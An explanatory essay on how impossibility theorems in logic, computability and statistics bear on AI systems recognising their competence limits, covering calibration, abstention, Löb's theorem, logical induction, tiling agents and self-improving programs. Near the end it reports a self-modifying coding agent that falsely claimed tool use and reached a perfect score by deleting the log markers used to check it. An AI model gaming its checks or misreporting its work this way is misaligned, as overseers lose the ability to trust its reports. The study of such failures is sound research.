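# What impossibility theorems imply for AI systems recognising their own competence limits

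## What would it mean for a system to know the limits of its competence?

The competence limit of an AI system is the boundary between the tasks or inputs it handles correctly and those it does not. A system that could find this boundary would be much easier to rely on, because it could pass everything beyond it to a person or another tool. Impossibility theorems in logic, computability theory, statistics and learning theory bear on whether a system can do this. The oldest, from the 1930s, are Kurt Gödel's theorem on what a formal theory can prove about itself and Alan Turing's on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Later theorems concern systems that learn from data, as today's language models do. "Knowing its limits" can mean several different things, and what any of these theorems implies for a particular model depends on which is meant.

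Some of the best language models of autumn 2026 could answer about seven in ten questions on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for factual recall. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 percent right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it must have got about 22 percent wrong and given a partial answer or none to the other 10 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score, 54, and when it failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one only 11 percent of the time. Those two figures imply that it got about 59 percent right and under 5 percent wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to more than a third. Carbon therefore had the higher net score despite getting fewer questions right, because it mostly held back when it didn't give a correct answer.

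### Four tasks

Someone who wants the first model to know its limits might be asking it to certify itself as a whole. To certify is to establish a claim of correctness by a proof, or by a statistical test with a stated error probability. Here the claim covers the system's answers in general, for example that it gets at least 65 percent of such questions right. A model could know this about itself and still not know which seven of the ten answers are right. It could also be wrong about its overall accuracy. In a quick experiment, Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked current models to estimate their own standing on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, a model from a lower tier of the same family, gave similar estimates. The models' estimates barely changed when they had access to the web and to coding tools,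 which they could have used to test themselves.

Verifying a single answer is a separate task from knowing the limits of a system's competence, and it is sometimes much easier. If a model factors 8,051 into 83 and 97, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying the two numbers, whether or not they trust the model. An answer to a question about a stranger's birthday can't be checked this way.

A third task is to attach a probability to each answer. A model is calibrated if, of the answers it gives with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise compares a model's stated confidence with its true accuracy at that level of confidence. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. The model with seven right answers out of ten could state 70 percent confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated, but a user would still not know which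 three answers to discard. This model lacks discrimination, meaning how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

Finally, the model might abstain, declining to answer questions beyond its competence. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of this behaviour, counts a reply as abstaining if it says "I don't know", expresses high uncertainty or points out what is wrong with the question, but not if it answers directly without any caveat. A model that declines every question is trivially sound, because it never asserts anything false. The number of wrong answers therefore means little without the number of right ones, and vice versa. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's older models, which answered 22 and 24 percent of a set of factual questions correctly. The first abstained on about half the questions and got 26 percent wrong,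 while the second hardly ever abstained and got 75 percent wrong.

Knowing more does not necessarily make it easier for a system to recognise the limits of its competence. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge how confident to be in its answer. A proof that one of the four tasks is impossible does not show that the other three are impossible without a further argument connecting them.

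### Training data, test data and the worst case

Developers make a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters, until its outputs fit a set of examples called the training data. A model could do well on these examples by memorising them, so developers measure its performance on other examples, the test data, which they keep out of training. Usually both sets come from the same source. Statisticians describe this source as a probability distribution, a rule that gives every possible example its chance of being drawn. It is like a very large bag of questions, some in many copies and some in only one, from which both training and test questions are drawn at random.

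A test score estimates how the model would do on more questions drawn from the same bag. Seven right out of ten gives an imprecise estimate, with a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run rate of about 35 to 93 percent. With 700 right out of 1,000, the interval narrows to roughly 67 to 73 percent. But even a very precise score is an average over the bag, so it does not identify the questions on which the model fails, and it does not carry over to a different bag. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) explains that training reduces error on examples from the original source but does not guarantee low error on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. A feature that helped with prediction in training may be irrelevant or misleading on these inputs.

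A worst-case guarantee is much more demanding than an average because it covers every allowed input, however rare. A system that errs on one question in a million has an excellent average but fails the guarantee. Most measurements of AI models are averages. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam comes somewhat closer to a worst-case test by measuring how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4 percent. Even a small error rate is likely to produce a mistake over enough tries. If a model has a 99 percent chance of getting a question right on each try, and the tries are independent, it has only about a 37 percent chance of getting 100 tries right in a row.

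### What an impossibility theorem rules out

Most of the theorems in this area show that no single method does a given job in every case of some class. Each method therefore fails in at least one case, but that case may differ from method to method, and it may be an odd one that nobody would meet in practice. So such a theorem by itself implies nothing about typical cases, or about a narrower class that leaves out the odd ones.

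The halting problem sets a rigid limit in theory, but its practical importance is less clear. *Solving the Unsolvable* (Vardi, 2011) describes Terminator, a software tool that tries to prove that programs stop. No such tool can succeed on every program, yet Terminator handled a large number of real programs and found subtle errors in Microsoft's software. Vardi's explanation is that programmers almost never write code that stops for deep reasons.

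Where no impossibility theorem applies, somebody still has to find a method and show that it works. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey several dozen such theorems and find that some are too specific, or rest on unstated assumptions that limit their use. They conclude that the results from logic and computability rule out 100 percent guarantees of safety, while probabilistic guarantees remain attainable. The first conclusion is a fair reading of those results, but the second needs more care because some impossibility theorems in statistics exclude probabilistic guarantees too.

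Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the theorems into five groups by the mechanism of their proofs. Two patterns of proof matter most for self-knowledge.

### The diagonal argument

Suppose a predictor has to announce whether Anna will raise her left hand or her right. Anna hears the announcement and raises the other one. The predictor will be wrong whichever hand it names.

Anna does not need free will, or even a mind, to defy the prediction. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) replaces her with a box that has a red light and a green light and flashes whichever one the prediction did not name. The box is easy to build and deterministic. Philosophers have argued over the puzzle since the 1960s, when Michael Scriven used it to argue for a limit on predicting human behaviour. Ismael points out that more knowledge or computing power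 would not help the predictor, because the prediction is itself one of the causes of what the box does. The box acts after the predictor finishes its calculation, however early that is.

A diagonal argument is a proof that takes any proposed judge and builds a case that does the opposite of what the judge says. The name comes from a table with one row for each judge, one column for each case, and a yes or no in every cell. The diagonal runs from the first judge's verdict on the first case to the second judge's verdict on the second case, and so on. Reversing each entry on it gives a new list of verdicts that differs from every row in at least one place, so it cannot be any row of the table. Georg Cantor used the idea to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. *Diagonalizing by Fixed-Points* (2013) describes a single schema, published by Noson Yanofsky in 2003, that covers Cantor's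 theorem, Gödel's, Turing's and many others. In the theorems about computer programs, a program takes Anna's role by running the judge on itself and then doing the opposite of what the judge says.

The argument needs every one of its conditions. If the predictor seals its forecast in an envelope, Anna has nothing to contradict, and the forecast may well be right. If it may abstain, it can stay sound by making no forecast about Anna. A second predictor that hears the first one's announcement and names the other hand will always be right. Anna's behaviour is therefore perfectly knowable, but not by the predictor whose announcement she acts on. In *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, Syrakos (2024) draws the deflationary conclusion that nobody can predict something while also acting to disprove the prediction, which he considers obvious. Ismael draws a more substantial conclusion about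 what a predictor inside the universe could ever know of the universe's total state. The deflationary reading is enough for competence limits, and it raises a practical question about each diagonal theorem, which is whether anything in the system's actual surroundings responds to its output by making that output wrong, as Anna does. Often nothing does, but an attacker who can query a spam filter and rewrite a message until the filter lets it through comes fairly close.

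### The indistinguishability argument

The second pattern can occur without an opponent. Suppose the training data contain the birthdays of a million people but not Maria Keller's. In one world she was born on 3 March and in another on 9 October, but the training data are the same in both. Training then produces the same model in both worlds (or, if training involves chance, the same models with the same probabilities). When asked for her birthday, the model behaves the same way in both worlds, although the correct answers differ.

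Let *p* be the probability that the model replies "3 March". It is right with probability *p* in the first world and at most 1 − *p* in the second. These probabilities cannot both exceed one half, so in at least one of the worlds the model is right at most half the time. With 365 possible dates instead of two, there is at least one world in which its chance of being right is at most 1 in 365. A larger model or a longer calculation would not help, because the information is missing from the input. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use birthdays as an example of facts with no pattern from which a model could work them out.

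This example shows how the four tasks differ. The model cannot certify any answer about Maria Keller, because it would produce the same certificate in a world where the answer is false. It can abstain, which makes it sound in every world. It can even be calibrated: if it gives each date a probability of 1 in 365, it will be about right over many such people, provided that births are spread evenly over the year. Its calibration therefore depends on an assumption about which worlds are likely.

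Ordinary machine learning has a similar problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) examined training procedures that can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. In deployment, these models behaved very differently from one another, in examples ranging from medical imaging to language processing. The test data could not show which model to prefer, for the same reason that the training data could not settle Maria Keller's birthday.

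More evidence would remove the obstacle, as would an assumption that rules out one of the worlds. A single document with the birthday in it would be enough. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and could be removed with more data. Brcic and Yampolskiy put harder cases in a separate group. In these cases, the process that generates the data destroys the information, and no amount of the same kind of data will recover it.

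### Four questions for every theorem

Because so much depends on the conditions, it helps to ask the same questions about each theorem: which systems and inputs it applies to, what information the system has, and what degree of certainty the theorem requires.

A corollary in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) shows how much the answers can matter. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) relative to a chosen set of tasks, and the corollary concerns the "impossibility of sound-and-complete self-certification". On a quick reading, it seems to show that an AI system could never find out whether it is an AGI.

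The systems are programs in a formally defined class, to which the paper applies a theorem about what programs can compute. Whether the result extends to a trained network of fixed size is a separate question. The inputs are the descriptions of all agents in the class, so although the result concerns self-certification, the procedure must give the right verdict on every agent, not only its own. For any single agent, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the correct verdict, and the difficulty is knowing which. The information available to the procedure is the agent's complete code, so more transparency would not help, whereas in the case of Maria Keller one more document settles the question. The certainty demanded is total, because the procedure must always reply and never be wrong. The corollary does not exclude a procedure that sometimes abstains, or one that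 is right about 99 percent of the agents anybody is likely to build.

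## Can a reasoning system prove that its own reasoning is sound?

The corollary about AGI concerns a procedure that must judge every agent in a class, whereas Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) concerns only one system and the claim that that system never proves a contradiction.

In Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the reasoning system is a formal theory, which consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Such a theory cannot prove the arithmetical statement that expresses its own consistency if it meets three conditions. A mechanical procedure must be able to list the axioms, the theory must contain enough arithmetic, and it must be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, has more than enough arithmetic.

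Gödel found a way to code formulas and proofs as numbers, so a theory about numbers can express claims about proofs. The claim that a statement *A* has a proof becomes the claim that a number with a certain arithmetical property exists. Logicians write this claim as □*A*. The theory's consistency is the statement that □(0 = 1) is false.

Soundness requires more than consistency. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". A contradiction in the new theory would mean that Peano arithmetic could refute the axiom and so prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. To affirm its own soundness, a theory would have to prove □*A* → *A* ("if *A* has a proof, then *A*") for every statement *A* in its language. Weaver (2013) points out in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their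 Own Soundness* that consistency is in effect the special case in which the theory can refute *A*.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb showed that a theory meeting Gödel's conditions can prove □*A* → *A* (if *A* is provable in the theory, then *A* is true) only if it can prove *A* itself. In that case the implication follows trivially from *A*, so proving it gives no further assurance that *A* is true.

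The argument resembles an old puzzle about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", from which careless reasoning derives Santa Claus. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the proof in twelve lines and lists what it needs. One ingredient is a self-referential sentence, which Gödel's coding supplies. The others are three properties of □:

- If the theory proves *A*, it also proves □*A*.
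- From □(*A* → *B*) and □*A*, the theory can derive □*B*.
- The theory proves □*A* → □□*A*. In other words, it can prove that whatever has a proof provably has one.

Now suppose that the theory proves □*A* → *A* for some particular *A*.

1. Gödel's coding yields a sentence *L* that the theory proves equivalent to □*L* → *A*, or "if *L* has a proof, then *A*".
2. Since the theory proves *L* → (□*L* → *A*), the first two properties give □*L* → (□□*L* → □*A*).
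3. The third property gives □*L* → □□*L*, which together with step 2 gives □*L* → □*A*.
4. By the supposition, □*A* → *A*. Therefore □*L* → *A*.
5. But □*L* → *A* is equivalent to *L*, so the theory has now proved *L*.
6. By the first property, it also proves □*L*.
7. Steps 4 and 6 give *A*.

Gödel's second theorem follows when *A* is 0 = 1. The statement that □(0 = 1) is false is logically equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so a theory that proved either one would also prove 0 = 1.

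This is a diagonal argument, with *L* in Anna's role. More time would not help the theory, and neither would more transparency, because its axioms and rules are already fully available to it through the coding. But Gödel's theorem concerns only proof, and leaves open what a system could learn about itself from weaker evidence. It also applies to theories, whose theorems include everything that follows from their axioms, whereas a language model can print "I am consistent" whether or not that is true. The theorem limits the model directly only if someone restricts the model to asserting what a fixed theory proves.

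### What a self-proof would be worth

An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. Someone who doubts that a theory is consistent would therefore learn nothing from the theory's own proof of its consistency.

A proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent has to use principles from outside it. Gerhard Gentzen gave one in 1936, using a form of induction along an ordering much longer than the whole numbers, which Peano arithmetic cannot justify. Anyone who doubts this form of induction can ask for a proof of it in turn. Gödel's theorem rules out a consistency proof from within the system, but such a proof would have had little value anyway, because anyone who doubted the system would also doubt its proof. In practice, the theorem limits systems that have to rely on conclusions they have not yet reached, or on those of another system that reasons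 in the same way.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this loss in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in some theory *T*, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that runs on faster hardware but uses the same theory and follows the same rule. From the successor's design, the agent can prove that if the successor takes an action *b*, then *T* proves that *b* is safe. To approve the successor, the agent must infer that *b* is safe from the fact that *T* proves it, which is an instance of □*A* → *A*. By Löb's theorem, it can make this inference only for actions that it can already prove safe by itself. It would have to work out in advance everything the successor might do, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor.

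The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory if *T* proves that theory sound. That successor can approve only successors that use a still weaker theory. An agent that starts with a hundred layers of such trust has none left after a hundred generations. Starting with infinitely many layers does not help, because logicians measure these layers by ordinal numbers, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. The successors also lose mathematical ability, because weaker theories prove fewer theorems.

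Weaver shows that the problem arises even without self-modification. Suppose a machine may perform some action once it has verified a statement *A*, and it builds an assistant to look for proofs in the same theory. If the assistant reports that it has found a proof of *A*, the machine cannot infer *A* from the report, even with a full description of how the assistant reasons. It must check every line of the proof itself, although it can already predict the result. A proof checker (a program that verifies each step mechanically) can do this quickly if the proof is short. That remedy is unavailable in another of Weaver's cases, where the machine has a short proof that a proof of *A* exists, but the proof of *A* itself is astronomically long.

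The machine's designers could fix both cases by letting it act on a proof of either *A* or □*A*, but they would be supplying their own trust in the theory from outside. Weaver then describes two cases this rule does not cover. The machine might prove "*A* or □*A*" without being able to prove either half. Or it might prove that each of *A*(0), *A*(1), *A*(2), ... has a proof, without being able to prove that *A*(*n*) holds for every *n*.

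No consistent theory of the kind Gödel considered can always get from a proof that every instance of a statement is provable to a proof that every instance is true. Let *A*(*n*) be the statement that *n* does not code a proof of 0 = 1. The theory can prove that every *A*(*n*) has a proof. Either *n* does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and a mechanical check establishes this, or it does, in which case the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including *A*(*n*). If the theory could then conclude that *A*(*n*) holds for every *n*, it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

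Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did find formal agents whose trust does not run out, though these agents reason from odd theories. One construction uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which trusts the next as long as a certain condition holds. The condition holds at every step, but no theory in the sequence can prove that it always will. In their example, the first theory proves that standard set theory is inconsistent, a claim hardly any mathematician accepts. Another construction contains a number *k* of unspecified value that drops by one with each generation, and the agent trusts its successor on the assumption that *k* has not yet reached zero. Unlike its designers, the agent doesn't know that *k* can be as large as they like. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not propose either construction as a realistic set of beliefs for an AI system.

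Giving an agent too much self-trust causes a different failure. In a model based on formal logic, *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* shows that naive approaches either prevent an agent from justifying obviously safe rewrites of itself or allow it to postpone an important task forever. Suppose the agent has to press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it can safely wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

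### Giving up arithmetic, length or truth

Some theories do prove their own consistency, because they do not meet Gödel's condition about arithmetic. Dan Willard has built a number of these self-verifying theories. They can state many facts about multiplication, but they cannot prove that any two numbers have a product. Roughly speaking, this prevents them from proving that the very large numbers needed for the diagonal construction exist. They also lose a good part of ordinary mathematics. Each theory proves its consistency from an axiom that asserts it, and Willard's achievement is to show that adding this axiom does not make the theory inconsistent. The axiom covers only a restricted style of proof, in which lemmas cannot be used freely. The reason to believe the axiom has to come from Willard's argument, which lies outside the system.

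For any given number *n*, a consistent theory with full arithmetic can still prove that none of its own proofs of at most *n* symbols ends in a contradiction. It could in principle do this by checking every string up to that length, but this would take exponentially long. In 1986 Pavel Pudlák showed that Peano arithmetic and similar theories have far shorter proofs of these statements, with lengths that grow only as a polynomial in *n*. Pudlák also showed that the lengths must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of *n*. For a machine with limited memory, a large enough *n* might cover every proof it could write down. However, an inconsistent theory would prove the same statements, so such a proof is useful only to someone who already trusts the theory for other reasons.

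Sergei Artemov has argued since 2019 that Peano arithmetic does prove its own consistency, if consistency is expressed as a list of statements instead of a single one. The list has one entry for each derivation *D*, stating that *D* does not end in 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic proves every entry, and it also proves that a certain recipe always produces these proofs. For each *D*, the recipe uses a definition of truth that works for formulas as complex as those in *D* to show that every line of *D* is true. No definition of truth available in Peano arithmetic works at all levels of complexity, so the recipe does not give a proof of the single statement.

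An obvious objection is that a result of this form is too easy to obtain. Weaver's argument about *A*(*n*) shows that any theory with enough arithmetic can prove that it has a proof of every entry on the list, even if the theory is inconsistent. Artemov's recipe is more informative because it explains why each derivation is harmless. The dispute over whether to call it a "consistency proof" is partly about what mathematicians in the 1920s were asking for. This dispute makes little difference to the Löbian obstacle, because an agent needs the general statement to approve a successor, and both sides agree that Peano arithmetic does not prove it.

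Another approach is to change what the agent assumes about its own beliefs. In the standard logic of belief, an agent never believes a contradiction, and whenever it believes something, it also believes that it believes it. Ahrenbach shows that these assumptions are inconsistent if the agent can reason about self-referential sentences. Since the agent accepts the axioms of the logic, it believes that it does not believe 0 = 1. Löb's theorem applies to belief as it does to proof, so the agent comes to believe 0 = 1. The problem is worse in the standard logic of knowledge, where "if the agent knows *A*, then *A*" is an axiom for every *A*. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows everything, true or false.

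A repair has to remove one of these assumptions. Banning self-referential sentences would be enough, but Ahrenbach objects that people can think about such sentences, and that game theory uses one to define common knowledge as something that everybody knows and knows to be common knowledge. Another option is to drop the axiom that knowledge is always true. The agent would then be more modest, affirming that its knowledge is true only for the particular things it actually knows. Ahrenbach thinks this break with the philosophical tradition would need a robust defence, and instead proposes two systems with relaxed axioms.

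Weaver's solution keeps a general self-endorsement but weakens it. It calls a statement "assertible" if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The axioms permit a step from *A* to "*A* is assertible", but not the reverse, and they do not assume that every statement is either assertible or not. The resulting system proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible, but it cannot infer from this that it is consistent.

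This is enough for all four of Weaver's cases if the designers let the machine act on any statement it proves assertible. For instance, if the machine has proved "*A* or □*A*", either half implies that *A* is assertible. Weaver also proves that this rule is safe if the original theory is sound, in the sense that the extended system never proves a false arithmetical statement assertible. Whoever relies on the machine has to supply the assumption of soundness from outside the machine.

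### Trust as a probability

Löb's theorem does not carry over to reasoning with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with this 2013 observation. But ordinary probability theory is a poor tool for doubts about logic, because it requires certainty about every logical consequence of a certainty, so someone who is sure of the axioms of arithmetic would have to be sure of every digit of π.

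*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm covers every statement in a formal language and revises its probabilities every day as a slow prover supplies new theorems. Each probability is the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Any sequence of prices that meets this criterion is a logical inductor, and its other properties follow from the criterion. For example, the prices cannot keep showing a pattern of error that a fast program could spot, because a trader could make money from it indefinitely.

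One of these properties concerns consistency. A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic assigns a probability to the claim that no proof below a certain length leads to a contradiction. This probability approaches 1 as the days pass, even if the length grows from day to day as fast as any computable function. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that this is unimpressive alone, since a program could achieve it by treating every theory as consistent until it found a contradiction. That program would classify inconsistent theories as consistent for a very long time. Given an efficiently computable list of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor learns to assign a low probability to their consistency in good time, even if the shortest contradictions are very long. Its probability for the unrestricted claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove by Gödel's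 theorem, settles strictly between 0 and 1.

Logical inductors also learn to predict their own probabilities, even where a diagonal argument might seem to prevent it. Suppose a sentence is true exactly if the inductor gives it a probability below 80 percent on day *n*. The sentence is then false if the inductor gives it 90 percent and true if the inductor gives it 10 percent. For a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the inductor's probabilities converge on 80 percent. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account published in 2017, compares this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that you will be less than 80 percent sure of this very claim tomorrow morning. Your best response is to move so close to 80 percent that you can't tell which side of it the scanner will show.

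Anna could always defeat a predictor that had to name one hand, but a predictor that may state a probability can choose one at the borderline. The inductor learns little by doing so, because its 80 percent does not distinguish the true sentences from the false ones. The figure is roughly calibrated, in the weak sense that the fraction of true sentences so far keeps returning to about 80 percent. Staying at the borderline works because the criterion only allows traders whose orders change continuously with the price. Such a trader cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 80 percent, so there is always a price at which it makes practically no profit.

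Of a logical inductor's properties, self-trust is the closest to what Löb's theorem rules out. Very roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 95 percent, then on that supposition it already gives the statement at least 95 percent, even if it currently considers the statement unlikely. The exception is paradoxical sentences, for which it can foresee that its later probability will be wrong.

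These guarantees hold only in the limit. A theorem in *Logical Induction* shows that a logical inductor would still be one if someone set all its probabilities on day 23 to zero. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about any particular day, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their known bounds on the speed of convergence as poor. They call the algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. It shows that a system can have well-founded trust in itself if it does not require proof, but it provides no test for whether a given system's self-trust is well founded.

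### Agents with no reason to change themselves

Demski and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent's decisions. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self, and a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. In the 2024 post *seeking collaborators*, Demski describes losing interest in the proof-based approach because agents that maximise expected value seem a better model than agents that must prove every action safe.

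Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which selects the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. One version of the theory chooses a complete policy, a response to every possible situation, in a single calculation. The tiling theorem for this version assumes that only outward behaviour affects how well a policy does. Every policy that involves self-modification then has an equally valuable alternative that behaves the same outwardly without any, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But it also never has to trust another agent, because it has already worked out all its later actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked for more than this. They wanted one agent to be able to trust another without predicting exactly what it would do.

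The other version chooses one action at a time, so it has real uncertainty about its other choices. It can also fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must choose a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between, and it receives $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red, although green would have been better. An agent like this has a good reason to modify itself, so the theorem has to rule such cases out. It assumes the following:

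- A self-modification changes the agent's response in only one other situation, and cannot force a further self-modification.
- Modifying itself is worth exactly as much as behaving in the same way outwardly and making the new choice anyway.
- The agent knows that its choices will come from its decision rule, though not what they will be.
- The action that looks best in one situation is also part of the best combination of actions across two situations.
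- The agent values the choice that its rule will make, whatever it turns out to be, at least as highly as the best choice it could name now.

Under these assumptions, the agent does not strictly prefer any self-modification. Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They would like to use logical induction to make the agent's reasoning about itself more realistic, but a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, and an updateless agent relies on its early probabilities. An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, shows that if the last assumption is off by some small amount, a self-modification can look better by at most that amount. It then describes learning agents for which the error averages out to zero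 over time, under further assumptions about the structure of their choices.

The theorem concerns the agent's own estimates, so an agent that badly misjudges the world could satisfy all the assumptions and see no reason to change. Tiling would preserve the agent's view of its competence limit whether that view was correct or mistaken.

### Gödel machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, first described in 2003, is a design for a program that improves itself by rewriting its own code. Its axioms describe its hardware, code, environment and goal. While the program works, part of it searches for proofs about possible rewrites, including rewrites of the search code. It makes a rewrite only after proving that doing so immediately will achieve more than continuing to search. If the axioms are right, every rewrite is an improvement in expectation.

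Schmidhuber acknowledged that Gödel's theorem limits the Gödel machine, which must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Löb's theorem suggests that some of these improvements would be quite ordinary. If the benefit of a rewrite depends on the new version's future proofs being correct, the machine faces the same problem as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent. Even without that problem, it is very hard to prove that a change to a complicated program will help in a complicated world, and the Gödel machine remains largely theoretical.

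Jenny Zhang and colleagues dropped the proofs in their *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system is a coding agent, a language model surrounded by a program that gives it tools and instructions. The agent proposes changes to this program, while the language model stays fixed. Each new version attempts a set of coding tasks. The system keeps an archive of working versions, including some that score poorly, because changes to a weak version sometimes lead to a strong one. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the best score rose from 20 to 50 percent.

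Gödel's and Löb's theorems do not prevent this approach, because the agent does not have to prove anything about its successor. It relies on a test score instead, and a change can raise the score without being an improvement. Zhang and colleagues found an example when they tried to stop the agent from claiming to have used tools it had not used. They scored each version by checking for certain markers in the agent's logs, and one version got a perfect score by removing the markers.

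## Can a program tell which questions it will answer correctly?

Gödel's theorem limits what a theory can prove about itself. In 1936 Alan Turing found a similar limit on what programs can compute about programs. No program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will stop on that input.

Suppose a program *H* could always tell whether a program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program *D* that takes the code of any program *P* as input and uses *H* to find out whether *P* stops when given its own code. If *H* outputs "stops", *D* runs forever, and if *H* outputs "runs forever", *D* stops. When *D* is given its own code, *H*'s output about *D* is therefore wrong either way.

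No program can solve the halting problem, and this also limits what a program can find out about its own answers. Suppose one program answers every halting question with yes or no, and another correctly marks each answer as right or wrong. Reversing the wrong answers would then solve the halting problem. So no program can mark all the answers correctly, whether it is separate from the first program or part of it. The first program must also get some questions wrong, a fact that often comes up in arguments about hallucination in language models.

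In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs compute. Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Correctly identifies prime numbers" is a property of this kind. "Stops within 100 steps" is not, because two programs can give the same outputs at different speeds. Running a program for 100 steps is enough to decide whether it has that property.

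The proof uses the halting problem. We can assume that programs that never stop lack the property, because if they have it, the same argument works for its opposite. Let *Q* be a program that has the property. To find out whether *P* stops on an input *x*, we can build a program that runs *P* on *x*, ignores the result, and then behaves like *Q*. If *P* stops, the new program has the property. If *P* runs forever, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. A procedure that could always detect the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

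Both theorems rule out a single procedure that works for all programs, but neither prevents anyone from verifying a particular program. For example, a program can test whether a number *n* is prime by dividing it by every whole number from 2 to *n* − 1, and a proof of a few lines shows that this program always stops and is always right. A general verifier can also avoid ever giving a wrong verdict if it may abstain, for instance by giving up after searching for a proof for an hour. The theorems imply that it must abstain on some programs, but they do not show how hard those programs are for anyone else to verify.

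### A program that its users can judge and the system cannot

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, argue that some of these programs are very easy. Their result concerns any AI system that receives an instance of a task and either answers or abstains, possibly with some randomness. They define three properties:

- **Accuracy.** Every answer that the system has any chance of giving is correct. This is soundness, extended to systems that involve chance.
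- **Trust.** A group of people trusts the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. They may base this assumption on proofs, on tests or on both, and they may be mistaken.
- **Human-level reasoning.** Whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no accurate, trusted system can be a human-level reasoner. Human-level reasoning is a strict requirement, because a system fails it by always abstaining on even one easy instance.

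Their main example is a system *A* that judges whether programs are "well-behaved", meaning that they stop on every input. Assume for now that *A* always gives an output and involves no chance. The proof uses a program *G* that contains the code of *A* and can reproduce its own code, which a standard programming trick makes possible. *G* works as follows:

1. It runs *A* on *G*'s own code.
2. If *A* outputs "well-behaved", *G* runs forever.
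3. If *A* outputs anything else, including "don't know", *G* stops.

If *A* outputs "well-behaved" for *G*, then *G* runs forever and *A* is wrong, so an accurate *A* never gives this output. But then *G* always stops, which makes it well-behaved, so "not well-behaved" would also be wrong and *A* has to abstain. Anyone who trusts *A* to be accurate can follow this argument and conclude that *G* is well-behaved, so they can solve an instance that *A* cannot.

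The full proof covers systems that involve chance or sometimes run forever. In this version, *G* receives a program *P* and a complete record of a run of *A*, and checks that the record is a possible run of *A* on *P*. If the run ends with the verdict that *P* is well-behaved, *G* runs *P* on the same input and changes the output. An accurate *A* only approves programs that stop, so *G* always stops. But if *A* had any chance of approving *G*, there would be a record of a run in which it did. Given *G* and that record, *G* would call itself with the same input forever.

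Similar constructions work for other tasks. Panigrahy and Sharan turn a halting question into a planning problem. The states are the stages of a program's run, and the goal is a stage at which the program has stopped. They also give a version with time limits, and one for any property covered by Rice's theorem, provided that a program does not gain the property just by running *A*.

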